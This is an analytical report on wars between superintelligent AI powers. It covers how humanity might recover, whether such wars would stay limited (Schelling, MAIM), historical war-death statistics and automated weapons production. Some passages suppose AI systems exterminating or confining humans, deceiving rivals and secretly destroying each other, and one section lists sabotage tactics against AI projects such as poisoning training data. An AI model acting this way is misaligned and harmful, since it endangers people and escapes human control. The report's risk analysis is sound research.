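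Rodriguez's main argument is statistical. If survivors live in *n* separate groups, and each group independently has a chance *q* of dying out, the chance that they all die out is *qⁿ*. Suppose eight million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. The chance of extinction is then 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. If the same people live in 80 groups of 100,000, at the same 99% risk per group, the chance of extinction rises to 45%. But she finds it hard to believe that groups that large would nearly always die out.

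The calculation assumes that the groups' fates are independent. A drought in Argentina does not kill farmers in New Zealand, so the assumption is reasonable for most natural dangers. But let *c* be the chance of a single cause that kills every group. The chance of extinction becomes

c + (1 − c)qⁿ.

With 800 groups and a *c* of 10%, it is about 10%, and it stays there however many more groups are added. Scattering protects people from accidents much better than it protects them from an enemy that is looking for them.

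Rodriguez then asked how long recovery would take, in a draft written between 2019 and 2020. She published it more than two years later with a warning that parts of it were probably substantially wrong. She considered a world that had fallen back to hunting and gathering. Farming would probably return, because people in several regions invented it independently after the last ice age. Whether industry would return is harder to judge, because the Industrial Revolution happened only once. Some historians think the Roman Empire and Song-dynasty China came close to industrializing. Others think the Industrial Revolution depended on Britain's rare combination of cheap coal, high wages, colonies and a culture of invention.

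Survivors would have fewer easily accessible natural resources than their ancestors did, but they would have books, scrap metal and engines to take apart. Rodriguez guessed that recovery would take between 100 and 3,700 years, or 1,000 to 33,000 years on pessimistic assumptions. Natural disasters have not wiped out the human genus in about 870,000 years, so she put the yearly risk of such an extinction at about 1 in 870,000. From this she estimated that humanity had a 97% to 99.99% chance of surviving until it recovered.

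This calculation is narrow because it covers only natural dangers. Even the natural record may make humanity look safer than it is, since *Extinction of the human species* notes that past cataclysms might have wiped people out had they happened today. Later replies to Rodriguez add that survivors might find working nuclear weapons, or that their society might collapse again after they rebuilt it. Some argue that modern technology could not be developed a second time. Rodriguez now thinks permanent stagnation is somewhat more likely than she did, mainly because severe warming could make farming harder for hundreds of thousands of years.

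### Recovery under a victorious AI

Both of her studies imagine survivors alone with the ruins. After a war between superintelligent powers, the winner may still be there.

Rodriguez thought survivors were unlikely to kill each other off with weapons of mass destruction. People who can barely feed themselves would struggle to use such weapons, could not reach groups all over the world without modern transport, and would risk killing themselves in the attack. None of these reasons would apply to an AI power that did not need food or clean air and whose factories, aircraft and satellites had survived.

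Even a small yearly risk from the victor would add up over the time recovery takes. If each year there were a 1 in 1,000 chance that the victor decided to exterminate the survivors, or built something that did so by accident, humanity would have about a 90% chance of lasting 100 years but only about a 2.5% chance of lasting 3,700. The 1 in 1,000 figure is invented and is nearly a thousand times the natural risk that Rodriguez used, but a victor indifferent to people could easily pose a greater risk.

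The victor could also keep people alive but never let them recover. It might see rebuilt human industry as a waste of land or as the source of its next rival. Redwood Research considers an AI that boils the oceans while keeping humans in a shelter, since a shelter would take fewer resources than preserving the planet. If this were permanent, it would be an existential catastrophe even though humanity survived.

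A friendlier victor could make recovery much faster. A government that won with its AI still under control could use its factories to feed survivors and rebuild their cities, and the survivors might never have to relearn farming. Rodriguez's scenario best fits a war that neither side wins, and that destroys both AI powers and the industry that sustained them. Survivors would then mostly face the dangers she studied, unless some weapons were still running.

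## The view that wars between AI powers would stay limited

Some people expect that AI powers at war would not use everything they have, because each side would have selfish reasons to hold back. The theory behind this view comes from Thomas Schelling, an American economist who studied nuclear strategy during the Cold War. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) argues that enemies are rarely opposed on everything. They disagree about who should win, but both want to avoid a war that ruins them.

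### How enemies keep a war limited

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the first chapter of his later book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling distinguishes brute force from coercion. An army uses brute force when it storms a town, and coercion when it shells the town until the mayor surrenders. Coercion requires someone on the other side who can give in. In 1847, the American general Winfield Scott halted outside Mexico City, partly because he feared the officials inside would scatter and leave nobody to negotiate with. The episode appears in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026), a blog post that reprints long passages from *Arms and Influence*.

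Coercion works only if the attacker knows what the enemy values and the enemy believes that giving in will stop the harm. A combatant that wanted only to destroy its enemy would have nothing to bargain for.

In a limited war, the two sides bargain over how to fight as well as who wins. They often cannot talk, so they make offers through their actions. A side that bombs airfields but never ports is offering to leave ports alone, and hopes the enemy will notice.

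The enemy is more likely to notice a conspicuous line, which Schelling calls a focal point. He tested the idea on a few dozen people with a map. Two opposing commanders who could not talk each had to choose a line for their troops to occupy, and they would clash unless the lines matched. Most players on both sides chose the river, and the other 15 drew 14 different lines.

Schelling concludes that an unspoken limit has to differ from the alternatives in kind, not in degree. Both sides can guess a rule of "no gas", while "some gas" raises the question of how much, where and against whom. The United States used no nuclear weapons in Korea, which was a clearer limit than ten would have been, because nothing obvious separates ten from eleven. Schelling adds that his analysis shows where to look for a limit, not how likely enemies are to find one. Military Strategy Magazine's *On Schelling and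 the Fallacy of Positive Doctrines* objects more broadly that such models are too simple to guide a commander in a real war.

Goldstein gives a small version of the problem in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*. If both sides hold back, each gets 0.4. If both fight without limits, each gets 0.1. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Let q be the chance that the enemy holds back. The expected payoffs are then:

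- holding back: 0.4q
- fighting without limits: 0.3q + 0.1(1 − q)

Holding back is better whenever q is above 0.5. A focal point helps by making each side more confident that the other will stop at the same line.

But this result depends on valuing an all-out attack on an enemy that is holding back at 0.3. If that value were 0.5, an all-out attack would be the better choice whatever the enemy did, and no focal point would keep the war limited. Superintelligent powers could easily be in that position if a surprise attack could destroy the other side completely, as it can in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model. The case that war would stay limited is therefore much stronger if each side could still hit back after a surprise attack.

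A limited war can also be terrible for the people who live where it is fought. In the Korean War, the United States did not bomb China, and its enemies did not attack American bases in Japan. These limits mostly protected people outside Korea, and Isegoria quotes Schelling's remark that within them the war was "all out".

### Why superintelligent powers might be better at restraint

Some wars escalate by mistake, as in Martin's story "Catalytic Conflict". A superintelligent power might be less likely to confuse a military exercise with an attack, and might predict more accurately how the enemy would respond to each move.

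It could also negotiate faster. Schelling worried that in a restrained nuclear war each side might have only a brief moment to judge whether the war was still limited, and that twelve hours of confusion over how to make contact could ruin the chance of keeping it limited. Two AI systems with a working channel could exchange many proposals in that time. They also might not need a limit as simple as a river. Human commanders need simple limits because they have to guess them from each other's actions. AI systems might agree on exactly ten missiles of a certain size against certain targets, if they could check that both sides kept to the agreement.

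Better forecasts might also end a war sooner. In the bargaining model, suppose that fighting would destroy 20% of whatever the two sides want. If both think the odds are even, each expects to get 40% of the original total by fighting, and an even split would give each 50%. But if each thinks it has a 65% chance of winning, each expects 52% from fighting, and no division can give both that much. Two powers that estimated their strength accurately would be less likely to both expect victory and keep fighting for that reason.

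However, a superintelligent power would face an enemy whose skill at deception matched its own skill at detection. Each side would have reason to exaggerate its strength and hide its best weapons. An accurate forecast could also make a war worse if it showed one side that an all-out attack would succeed. Greater intelligence would probably prevent some blunders, but it would not remove a real advantage in striking hard and early. Nobody has evidence about how superintelligent systems would behave in this position.

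### What they might choose to attack

A power that wanted to weaken an AI rival with little effort would probably attack its code and data centres first. A. Nobody, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagines a war that humans barely notice. One AI secretly maps a rival's hardware, backups and defences, then destroys them all within seconds. The rival's developers see a system fail for no clear reason and start rebuilding it. Killing an AI this way would take far less effort than killing humanity, because the attacker would not need to reach people on every continent.

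The story is speculation, and it depends on the attacker finding every copy of its rival. A. Nobody accepts that a superintelligence would keep backups and suggests that the attacker would wait until it had located them, but an equally capable rival could presumably hide some. If the war did not end in the first few seconds, the attacker might attack power stations that people also use. In the essay, the winning AI goes on to exterminate humanity anyway, for the reason Soares gives in his argument from safety.

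AI powers could also fight through proxies, or in places where few people live. During the Cold War, a "limited war" usually meant one that left the American and Soviet homelands alone. Schelling notes that the United States once gave French forces in Indochina only equipment, a limit that others could easily recognise because there were no American troops there at all. Two AI powers might likewise arm smaller states, or send drones to fight over the open ocean. A battle over the ocean could spare nearly everyone, but a proxy war would harm people living where it was fought, even if it spared those in the two powers' own territory.

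### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how rival states might keep a conflict over AI below the level of open war. This arrangement, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), is named after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without expecting a devastating reply.

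Under MAIM, a state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Rivals would have reason to do this whether they expected the project to succeed or the AI to escape control, because either outcome could threaten their survival. If every state knows this, none has much reason to seek sole control.

Hendrycks and colleagues set out the possible attacks as a ladder:

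- Espionage. Spies read the developers' messages and break into their phones.
- Covert sabotage. Insiders or hackers tamper with training data or make chips fail more often, so that the finished AI is disappointing.
- Overt cyberattack. Hackers delete code, or visibly disrupt a data centre or the power plant that supplies it.
- Physical attack. Missiles or bombs hit the data centre or its power plant.
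- Broader hostilities. The attacker strikes many data centres, or threatens things that have nothing to do with AI.

They think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. Their model for covert sabotage is Stuxnet, a computer worm aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment programme.

They also think a state would struggle to protect its project. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. An underground one could take three to five times as long to build and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could sabotage it during construction.

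Hendrycks and colleagues say the standoff needs careful maintenance. Governments would have to keep large stocks of AI chips away from extremists and reckless regimes. Each side would need to know how the other might escalate, and both would have to leave their data centres unfortified. They recommend building large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would not endanger residents. They also want inspections to help rivals distinguish a bid for superintelligence from an ordinary consumer service.

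MAIM is meant to work before anyone has superintelligence, and would probably delay its arrival. It therefore plausibly explains how a conflict over AI might begin with small attacks, but is much less informative about a war between two powers that already had superintelligent AI. By then, each might have copied its systems to thousands of sites, and sabotaging one project would no longer disable the enemy.

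### Where the ladder could fail

Attacks on the lower rungs of the escalation ladder are hard to detect, which is a problem if limits have to be conspicuous. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, and Hendrycks and colleagues point out that this gives hackers cover. But a government that mistakes sabotage for an ordinary failure misses the warning. A government may also blame a rival for a failure that was accidental. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, so that nobody misreads an attack. That would help, but a government that knows a rival is willing to attack still may not know whether the rival caused a particular fault.

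The line between hacking and bombing is much clearer, but a cyberattack that wrecks a power plant may do as much damage as a missile, and the victim may not care which one caused it.

States might also have little time to respond. Hendrycks and colleagues calculate that a tenfold speedup would fit a decade of AI development into a year. A rival that discovered such a project late might skip milder responses and bomb it. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* explains that a state that expects to be much weaker next year has reason to attack while it still can, as Israel did when it bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. The danger is greatest when the change in power is large and sudden. The paper applies this reasoning to humans facing fast-improving AI, but takes it from research on wars between states, so it fits MAIM at least as well.

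A state might also refuse to accept the escalation ladder at all. Schelling argued that during the Cold War, the United States was more likely to answer a local attack with nuclear weapons if it thought the exchange would stay limited, so the Soviet Union had a reason not to discuss limits. A state close to superintelligence could likewise declare that it would treat a strike on a data centre as the start of a nuclear war. The threat might prevent the strike, but if the rival struck anyway, the two sides would be at war with no limits that both accepted.

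Bystanders could also be hurt well below the top of the escalation ladder, because a power plant may supply both a data centre and a town. At the top, the attacker may strike targets unrelated to AI. Schelling warned that when a side retaliates wherever it likes, the victim finds it much harder to tell what limits that side is offering to observe.

### Goldstein's missing focal points

Goldstein doubts that humans and AI systems would find limits that both would respect. Following Schelling, he argues that limits often need some symmetry between the sides. For example, two sides can each spare the other's civilians in return for the same treatment only if both have civilians.

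An AI side may have no civilians, since any of its systems could join the war. It may also have no farms or homes, so humans could not offer to spare them in exchange for the safety of their own. Germs would not harm it, so it would gain little from a mutual ban on biological weapons. Its data centres may stand inside human cities, where people could not bomb them without killing their own side. Distance might not help much either. Human armies lose strength as they move away from home, which makes it easier for rivals on different continents to leave each other alone, but an AI may have no home.

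Goldstein suggests creating some of the missing symmetry. Humans could give AI systems their own territory, such as Antarctica, so that a war might be confined to its borders. They could also publish "price lists", an idea from the physicist Leo Szilard, which would match each human city to a computing cluster. Such a list would be arbitrary, but so are many focal points. Finding a fair match is the harder problem, because an AI with good backups might lose little if a cluster were destroyed, and would then have little reason to spare the city.

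He considers a war between humans and AI of similar ability, because he thinks a war between very unequal sides would be like people stepping on anthills, with the stronger side losing too little for bargaining to matter. His argument therefore applies best to an early mixed war, before the AI side is far stronger. It applies least to a war between two governments, which both have cities and populations to lose and a long record of shared rules, however well those rules have held.

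### Whether two AI systems would have the same problem

Two AI systems would probably find it easier to agree on limits with each other than with people, because both would have chips, power supplies and stored copies of themselves. Each could therefore threaten or spare the same kinds of things. They could recognise a rule against physical attacks, or against destroying an enemy's last copy.

AI powers might also recognise the same limits. Schelling observed that a focal point depends on who is looking for it. Ordinary people trying to find each other in a circular field may go to its centre, but only people who know some mathematics would think of meeting at the centre of gravity of an irregular one. Two systems trained on much of the same human writing might both think of rivers, borders and the ban on nuclear weapons. Systems with very different designs might not, though they could still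 negotiate limits if they had a reliable way to communicate.

But these limits would not necessarily protect people. If two AI systems agreed to spare only each other's data centres, they could still attack farmland, ports and mines. If neither system loses anything when humans die, neither has a reason to ask that the agreement cover cities. The safest place to live might then be beside a data centre, where Hendrycks and colleagues would prefer that nobody lived.

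## What past wars show about deadliness and the civilian share of deaths

Past wars give some support to each of the three views. Most have stayed small, even between states that could have fought much harder, which fits the view that wars between AI powers would stay limited. But a few have grown thousands of times larger than the typical war, and nobody has found a size at which wars reliably stop growing. Humans fought on both sides of all these wars, which limits what we can learn from them about superintelligent powers.

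### Three measures of deadliness

Whether war has become deadlier since 1800 depends on the measure, because deaths per war, deaths as a share of world population, and the destructive power of weapons have changed in different ways.

Deaths per war show no clear trend. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) covers the 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003 and caused at least 1,000 battle deaths, which exclude civilians. The Second World War had the most, at 16.6 million. Wars with more than about 26,600 battle deaths began every 6.2 years on average before 1940, and every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003.

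To test whether the quiet after 1940 reflected a real change, Clauset simulated many histories in which the size of each war was a random draw from the whole record. About 62% of them contained a stretch at least as quiet. He calculated that the quiet would have to last about a hundred years beyond 2003 to be convincing evidence of a change. The test is too weak to detect a modest improvement, so it doesn't rule one out.

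As a share of world population, deaths in the largest wars rose until 1945 and have been far lower since. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) collects death toll estimates for 565 conflicts over 2,000 years, counting civilians as well as soldiers. Its middle estimates are about 0.9% of humanity for the First World War and 3.2% for the Second. The highest is 19%, for the Three Kingdoms wars in ancient China, though death tolls that old are very uncertain.

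There are about eight times as many people now as in 1800, so a war that kills a given number now kills a much smaller share of humanity. Clauset thinks this makes the share a poor way to look for trends, because using it assumes that doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen bloodier. That is a good objection for forecasting how large wars will be, but the share is what matters for humanity's survival.

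Weapons have become much more powerful. A heavy bomber in 1944 carried a few tonnes of explosive. The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima a year later had the force of about 15,000 tonnes, and the largest bomb ever tested, by the Soviet Union in 1961, had the force of about 50 million. According to 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict*, the world had 300 nuclear warheads in 1950 and more than 64,000 in 1986. The stock has since fallen to about 12,000. Vasco Grilo's *Can a war cause human extinction* cites an estimate that the area nuclear weapons could destroy in a first strike has fallen by 89% since its peak in 1962.

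More powerful weapons have not so far led to more deaths per war. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, perhaps because of deterrence and perhaps partly because of luck. Explosive power may also be a poor guide to how deadly future weapons will be. A small drone that can recognise a face may be deadlier than a large bomb that misses. A reader of one essay on the size of wars points out that a weapon twice as accurate needs only an eighth of the force to be as lethal.

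### Why a few wars are so much larger than the rest

War death tolls vary far more than adult heights, which cluster around an average. Clauset imagines Americans whose heights vary as much as death tolls do, but with the same average as now. About 180 million of them would be only 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

The mathematical name for this pattern is a power law. The probability that a war kills *x* people is proportional to

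x^(−α),

for every *x* above some minimum size, where α is a constant that researchers estimate from the data. A smaller α means that very large wars are more common. The chance that a war above the minimum size, m, kills at least *x* people is

(x / m)^(−(α − 1)).

Clauset found an α of 1.53 ± 0.07 for the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths. Smaller wars did not fit the pattern as well. At that value, about 30% of the wars that reach a given size, whether ten thousand deaths or a million, go on to reach ten times that size, because 10^(−0.53) is about 0.30. The formula also predicts about 0.8 wars as large as the Second World War among the 51, and there was one.

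Other researchers get similar values. Chatterjee and Chakrabarti (2016), in *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters*, found exponents of 1.54 to 1.64 in three databases of war deaths, two of which begin after 1945. Spagat, van Weezel and colleagues (2019), in *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict*, put the usual range for whole wars at 1.5 to 1.7. For single attacks and battles within a war, the exponent is closer to 2.5, so extreme events are rarer. In their simulations, the difference arises because some wars happen to have both unusually many attacks and an unusually high proportion of large ones, so their total death tolls are enormous.

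A war could become large because it starts with intense fighting, lasts a long time, or escalates. Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, compared these explanations using yearly battle deaths from 1946 to 2008. They divided each year's deaths in a war by the previous year's, so a result of 10 means the fighting became ten times as deadly.

In the civil wars studied, such a jump was about as likely as an equally large fall. Very large civil wars tended to de-escalate, but wars between states remained at risk of escalating further. A war's length explained little about its death toll. One civil war in Ethiopia had lasted 25 years by 2008 and killed about 650 people, while the Chinese civil war killed more than a million soldiers in the four years from 1946. Models without escalation could not produce wars as large as the real ones.

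The finding is less secure for wars between states, because only 18 of them lasted long enough to be useful. Clauset and colleagues therefore took the pattern from civil wars and adjusted it until it matched the sizes of interstate wars over two centuries. The match shows that escalation could explain the largest interstate wars, but it doesn't show that escalation did. If it did, a war's size in its first year is a poor guide to its final size. A war between AI powers that began with sabotage of a single data centre could still become very large.

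### Extrapolating to eight billion deaths

The same formula gives a probability that a war would kill everyone. Eight billion is about 1.13 million times Clauset's minimum of 7,061, so the chance for a war above that minimum is

(1,130,000)^(−0.53) ≈ 0.0006,

or about 6 in 10,000. There were 51 such wars in 181 years, or about 28 a century. At that rate, the chance of a war with eight billion battle deaths is about 2% a century.

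The political scientist Bear Braumoeller made a similar calculation in *Only the Dead* (2019), which argues that wars have not become less deadly over the past two centuries. His figures, as reported in Stephen Clare and Rani Martin's *How bad could a war get*, give a war a 1 in 200 chance of becoming twice as large as the Second World War and a 3 in 10,000 chance of killing eight billion people.

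Braumoeller's 3 in 10,000 agrees well with the 6 in 10,000 from Clauset's fit, which covers only wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths. Only about half of all interstate wars are that deadly, and Braumoeller counts the smaller ones too. Clare and Rani Martin calculate that, at one new war every two years, Braumoeller's figure implies about a 1.2% chance of an extinction-level war by 2100.

These results depend heavily on the exponent. The chance per century falls from about 5% to 0.7% as the exponent rises from 1.46 to 1.60, the uncertainty range of Clauset's estimate. An exponent of 1.7, the top of Spagat and colleagues' range, would bring it below 0.2%. All of these exponents fit past wars reasonably well, but they give very different chances for a war hundreds of times larger than any in the data.

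An ordinary power law also has no upper limit, so it allows a war to kill more people than exist. With an exponent below 2, the average number of deaths per war is infinite. Cirillo and Taleb dealt with this by making world population the ceiling. They converted the deaths in each conflict, *y*, into a new number

z = L − H log[(H − y) / (H − L)],

where *H* is the world population, which they set at 7.2 billion, and *L* is the smallest conflict they include. The conversion hardly changes ordinary wars: 73 million deaths become about 73.4 million. But 3.6 billion deaths become about 5 billion, and the death of 99% of humanity becomes about 33 billion. A war that killed everyone would be infinitely large on this scale. They could then fit a curve with no upper limit to the converted numbers and translate the results back.

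One estimate of the true average death toll for conflicts that killed the equivalent of at least 145,000 people in today's population is about 37 million, compared with an average of 18 million in the historical record. The recorded average is probably too low because the record is too short to include the rarest and largest conflicts.

The ceiling keeps the average finite but does not make the chance of near-extinction negligible. Their fitted values imply that about 1 in 1,000 conflicts above the same threshold would kill at least 90% of humanity. No conflict has come close to killing that share, so we can't check whether the curve has the right shape there.

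### Why the extrapolation is weak evidence

Eight billion deaths is about 480 times the battle deaths of the Second World War. The calculation is right only if wars keep growing in the same way over that whole range, which would mean that about 4% of wars that reached the size of the Second World War would go on to kill everyone. That is hard to believe without an explanation of how the fighting would reach fishermen in Tasmania or herders in Mongolia.

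A power law can fit every recorded event and still be badly wrong about much larger ones, as earthquakes show. Chatterjee and Chakrabarti found an exponent of 1.51 for deaths in earthquakes that killed more than 1,000 people. The same arithmetic would give each such earthquake about a 3 in 10,000 chance of killing eight billion. No earthquake could kill that many, because the ground shakes violently only in one region. Whether a power law would also be wrong about much larger wars depends on what weapons can reach, which statistics on past wars can't settle.

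The calculation could also be too low, because it counts only battle deaths. Total deaths in the Second World War were about 4.4 times its battle deaths. If that ratio held in a much larger war, about 1.8 billion battle deaths would be enough for humanity to die out, and the estimated chance of extinction would roughly double to nearly 4% a century. The ratio might be quite different in a war with other weapons.

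Changes in weapons are a problem for any estimate based on past wars. In the nineteenth century, no army had the means to kill everyone. Clare and Rani Martin point to the Paraguayan War of 1864–70, which may have killed more than half of Paraguay's people but could never have threatened all of humanity. They think nuclear, biological and autonomous weapons may have removed that limit. If so, combining wars from before and after the change underestimates the danger today. But nuclear weapons may also have made leaders more careful, which would tend to make the estimate too high.

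Other curves fit the same wars as well as a power law does. Grilo tried 111 types of curve on the years with the most military deaths, measured as a share of world population. His preferred estimate of the chance that a war causes extinction in a given year was about 6 in 100 trillion. A power law fitted to the same data gave about 1 in 8,000, almost the same as Clare's earlier estimate. Among the 102 curves that fitted almost perfectly, the yearly chance ranged from zero to 15.7%, so we can't tell from the data which estimate is right.

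Grilo used the median of the estimates, which ignores the few curves that give a high risk. He argues that one badly chosen curve should not determine the answer. But if there is even a small chance that one of those curves is right, it would account for nearly all of the risk. The median is useful for showing that past wars don't require us to expect extinction, but it is not a good basis for judging how safe people are.

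Clare conceded in reply that his estimate had been too high, but thought Grilo's was far too low, since it would mean one extinction-level war in about 15 trillion years in a world with 12,000 nuclear warheads and several tense rivalries. Clauset, who had worked on these statistics for 20 years, also commented on Grilo's post, writing that such calculations "are fun, but they are not science".

Clare's published estimates involve a lot of judgement. He first put the chance of a war at least as bad as the Second World War by 2100 at about 10%, and the chance of an extinction-level war at about 1%. He got the second figure by reducing Braumoeller's extrapolation to allow for the possibility that large wars have become less likely. In his article for 80,000 Hours, he gives a range of 0.05% to 2% for an existential catastrophe caused directly by war in the next century. Existential catastrophe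 includes more than extinction, and the top of the range is 40 times the bottom. The range seems to reflect fairly how little anyone knows, but it comes from Clare's judgement and not directly from the historical record.

### The claim that 90% of war victims are civilians

Counts of battle deaths leave out bystanders, who matter most for this report. Officials and charities have often claimed that civilians make up about 90% of deaths in modern wars. The European Union's 2003 security strategy, for example, applied that figure to wars since 1990. Some versions of the claim add that the share was only about 5% around 1900, which would mean that civilians had almost completely replaced soldiers as the victims of war within a century.

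In his 2010 article *Lives and Statistics*, Adam Roberts, an Oxford scholar of international relations, traced the claim that nine in ten people killed in war are civilians largely to two publications from 1991. One, from Uppsala University, found that nine in ten "victims" of war were civilians, but it counted refugees and displaced people who were still alive. In the other, Ruth Leger Sivard estimated that civilians made up close to 90% of war deaths in the single year 1990, including deaths from famines linked to war. Neither publication showed that nine in ten people killed by weapons were civilians.

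The Bosnian war of 1992–95 is a good test because researchers in Sarajevo listed the dead by name. They recorded about 97,000 deaths, about 41% of them civilian. Soldiers made up most of the dead, even though the war was notorious for massacres and the shelling of cities.

The figures for the world wars are less exact. Grilo's data contain about 9.3 million military deaths for 1914–18 and 17.8 million for 1939–45, including soldiers who died of disease and hunger. Subtracting these from Cirillo and Taleb's lowest and highest totals gives a civilian share of 37% to 50% for the First World War and 63% to 79% for the Second. The two datasets may not cover exactly the same deaths, but that would not easily explain such a large difference between the wars.

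The civilian share of deaths does not seem to have risen steadily over the longer term. The peace researcher William Eckhardt studied wars from 1700 to 1987 and found that civilians made up about half of the dead in each century. The share varies much more between individual wars, and it can depend more on where a war is fought than on when. In the Falklands War of 1982, which Britain and Argentina fought mostly at sea and on thinly populated islands, three of the roughly 900 dead were civilians.

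Current figures do not give a simple civilian share either. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, which publishes the most widely used yearly count, sorts deaths by type of violence. It recorded about 160,000 deaths from organised violence in 2024. About 14,000 of them, or 9%, came from deliberate attacks on civilians outside the fighting between armed groups. The civilian share must be higher, because civilians who die when an army shells an enemy town are counted as deaths in the fighting between armies. In many places, nobody can establish who was a fighter.

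Civilians can make up 90% of a war's deaths if indirect deaths are counted, since these outnumber direct deaths in some wars. But 90% is wrong as a general figure for people killed by weapons. This matters for predictions about AI war, because anyone who assumes that civilians already make up 90% of direct deaths will see a war that kills mostly bystanders as normal. Data from the best-documented wars suggest that such a war would be unusual, though the Second World War came fairly close.

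### Wars fought without soldiers

The statistics on past wars use military deaths to measure a war's size, which is reasonable when armies consist of people. But a war between robot armies might have no military deaths. It could starve 100 million people and still not appear in the data Clauset used, which include only wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths.

The civilian share would also lose its meaning. A naval battle between drones that accidentally killed 50 fishermen would have a civilian share of 100%, and so would a war that killed everyone on Earth. A prediction that nearly all the dead in an AI war would be civilians may well be right, but it doesn't indicate how many people would die.

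Replacing soldiers with robots would save the people who would otherwise have fought, who made up at least half of the dead in the First World War. But soldiers' deaths were also a reason to stop fighting. The political scientists Cioffi-Revilla and Midlarsky argue that very large wars are rarer than a power law predicts, partly because public pressure to end a war grows as it draws in more of the population. Clare and Rani Martin are not fully convinced, and the Second World War is a reason for doubt, since several governments kept fighting after losing millions of people. Still, Russia left the First World War after its army and public had turned against it. A government that fought with robots would face less of that pressure, at least until the war reached its own people, and an AI system with no public would face none.

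Partial automation has not removed people from the battlefield. Drones do much of the killing in Ukraine, yet 80,000 Hours estimates that about one million people have been killed or wounded since Russia's invasion. The drones still need operators, and soldiers still hold the ground. The war in Ukraine is the closest existing example of a war between machines, but it doesn't show what would happen if neither side needed troops.

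Past wars also escalated slowly enough for people to notice the burden. Clauset and colleagues note that fighting harder year after year requires a state to build new capacity or take resources from civilians, which is politically and practically difficult. They expected this to make repeated escalation uncommon. A power whose robots could build more robots might escalate for longer without asking its population for soldiers, workers or consent. Its main limit would be how quickly its factories could replace lost machines.

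## How many weapons automated industry could produce

War production has usually run short of people. From 1940 to 1944, American factories built more than 300,000 aircraft and 86,000 tanks, according to Pirate Wires' *The Ethos of the Divine Age*, an admiring magazine essay. The country had to train millions of workers while the army drafted millions of men. It also had to convert car factories, replace the natural rubber it could no longer import, and teach crews to use the new weapons.

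Money and urgency shorten these delays but don't eliminate them. In a study for the research institute Epoch AI, *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) compared how fast output grew before and after sudden wartime demand. Growth in American fighter production rose from 1.25-fold a year to 2.8-fold, and growth in Soviet tank production from 1.32-fold to 1.91-fold. The United States took four years to build up synthetic rubber production from almost nothing. American and European output of artillery shells was flat before the war in Ukraine and then grew about 1.7-fold a year.

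Full automation would remove the need for factory workers and, if weapons could operate themselves, for trained soldiers. A power would still need materials, energy and factories, which take time to build. But robots could do the mining and building, so these limits would ease as the number of robots grew. Once robots could build the factories that make robots, industry would grow very fast, which is called an industrial explosion.

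### Three stages of an industrial explosion

Much of the discussion comes from Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Davidson and Hadshar. They call it rough work and have limited confidence in its methods.

They expect the explosion to begin with people still doing the physical work under AI direction. A worker might wear a camera and get advice on every task. The best workers in a firm produce up to twice as much as the average, and the best firms about three times as much as the average firm. People who had lost office jobs to AI could double the number of manual workers. Multiplying these gives a 12-fold increase in output, which they round to ten. Studies have measured the gaps between workers and between firms, but nobody knows whether AI could close them. Multiplying the gaps may also count some gains twice, since the best firms do better partly by hiring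 better workers.

In the next stage, factories run without people, and the number of robots doubles in about a year. One passage of the appendix gives "a few years" instead, and the latest doubling of the world's robots took six years. Forethought derives the one-year figure in two ways. First, American manufacturers own buildings and equipment worth about twice what they produce in a year, so they would need about two years to reproduce them, and better management by AI might cut that by a factor of two to four. Second, a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year would pay for itself in five months. The cost of new factories and of building quickly lengthens this to between one and two years, and cheap AI engineering brings it back to about one. Both calculations start from real prices, but the corrections are judgements, and some change the answer by a factor of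 two or more.

Growth would then speed up, because robots get cheaper to make as factories gain experience. From the record of other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. Suppose it takes three, and the first three doublings last a year each. The next three then last six months each, the three after that three months each, and the total time can never exceed

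3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 6 years.

After 18 doublings, in just under six years, the doubling time would be less than a week. If the growth rate took five doublings to double instead of three, growth would approach infinity at ten years. Some constraint would stop it well before that. Forethought estimates that the Earth could support about 100 trillion humanoid robots, roughly 12,000 for each living person, if they ran on 5% of the sunlight that reaches the planet.

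In the last stage, very small machines double their numbers in days or weeks. This rate is based on an analogy with animals. In good conditions, fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so physics allows complicated things to copy themselves that quickly. But rats depend on food that other organisms have made, and they can't build industrial equipment such as a steel mill, so the comparison doesn't show that anyone could make industrial machines that double as fast.

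### Binder's calculation of the maximum growth rate

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, provides firmer support for the estimate of one doubling a year. His *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others, such as the electricity and ore used to make aluminium and the aluminium used to make aircraft. Early in the Cold War, military planners used such tables to study how fast industry could switch back to making arms.

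From them he calculates a maximum growth rate, which is the fastest pace an economy can sustain if it reinvests everything it produces. Suppose the only product is machines, and 100 machines can build 80 more a year while 10 wear out. The stock then grows at 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 a year. The doubling time is ln 2 divided by the growth rate, or about one year.

With many industries, the output of each has to cover everything the others need from it:

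x = Ax + Dx + gBx.

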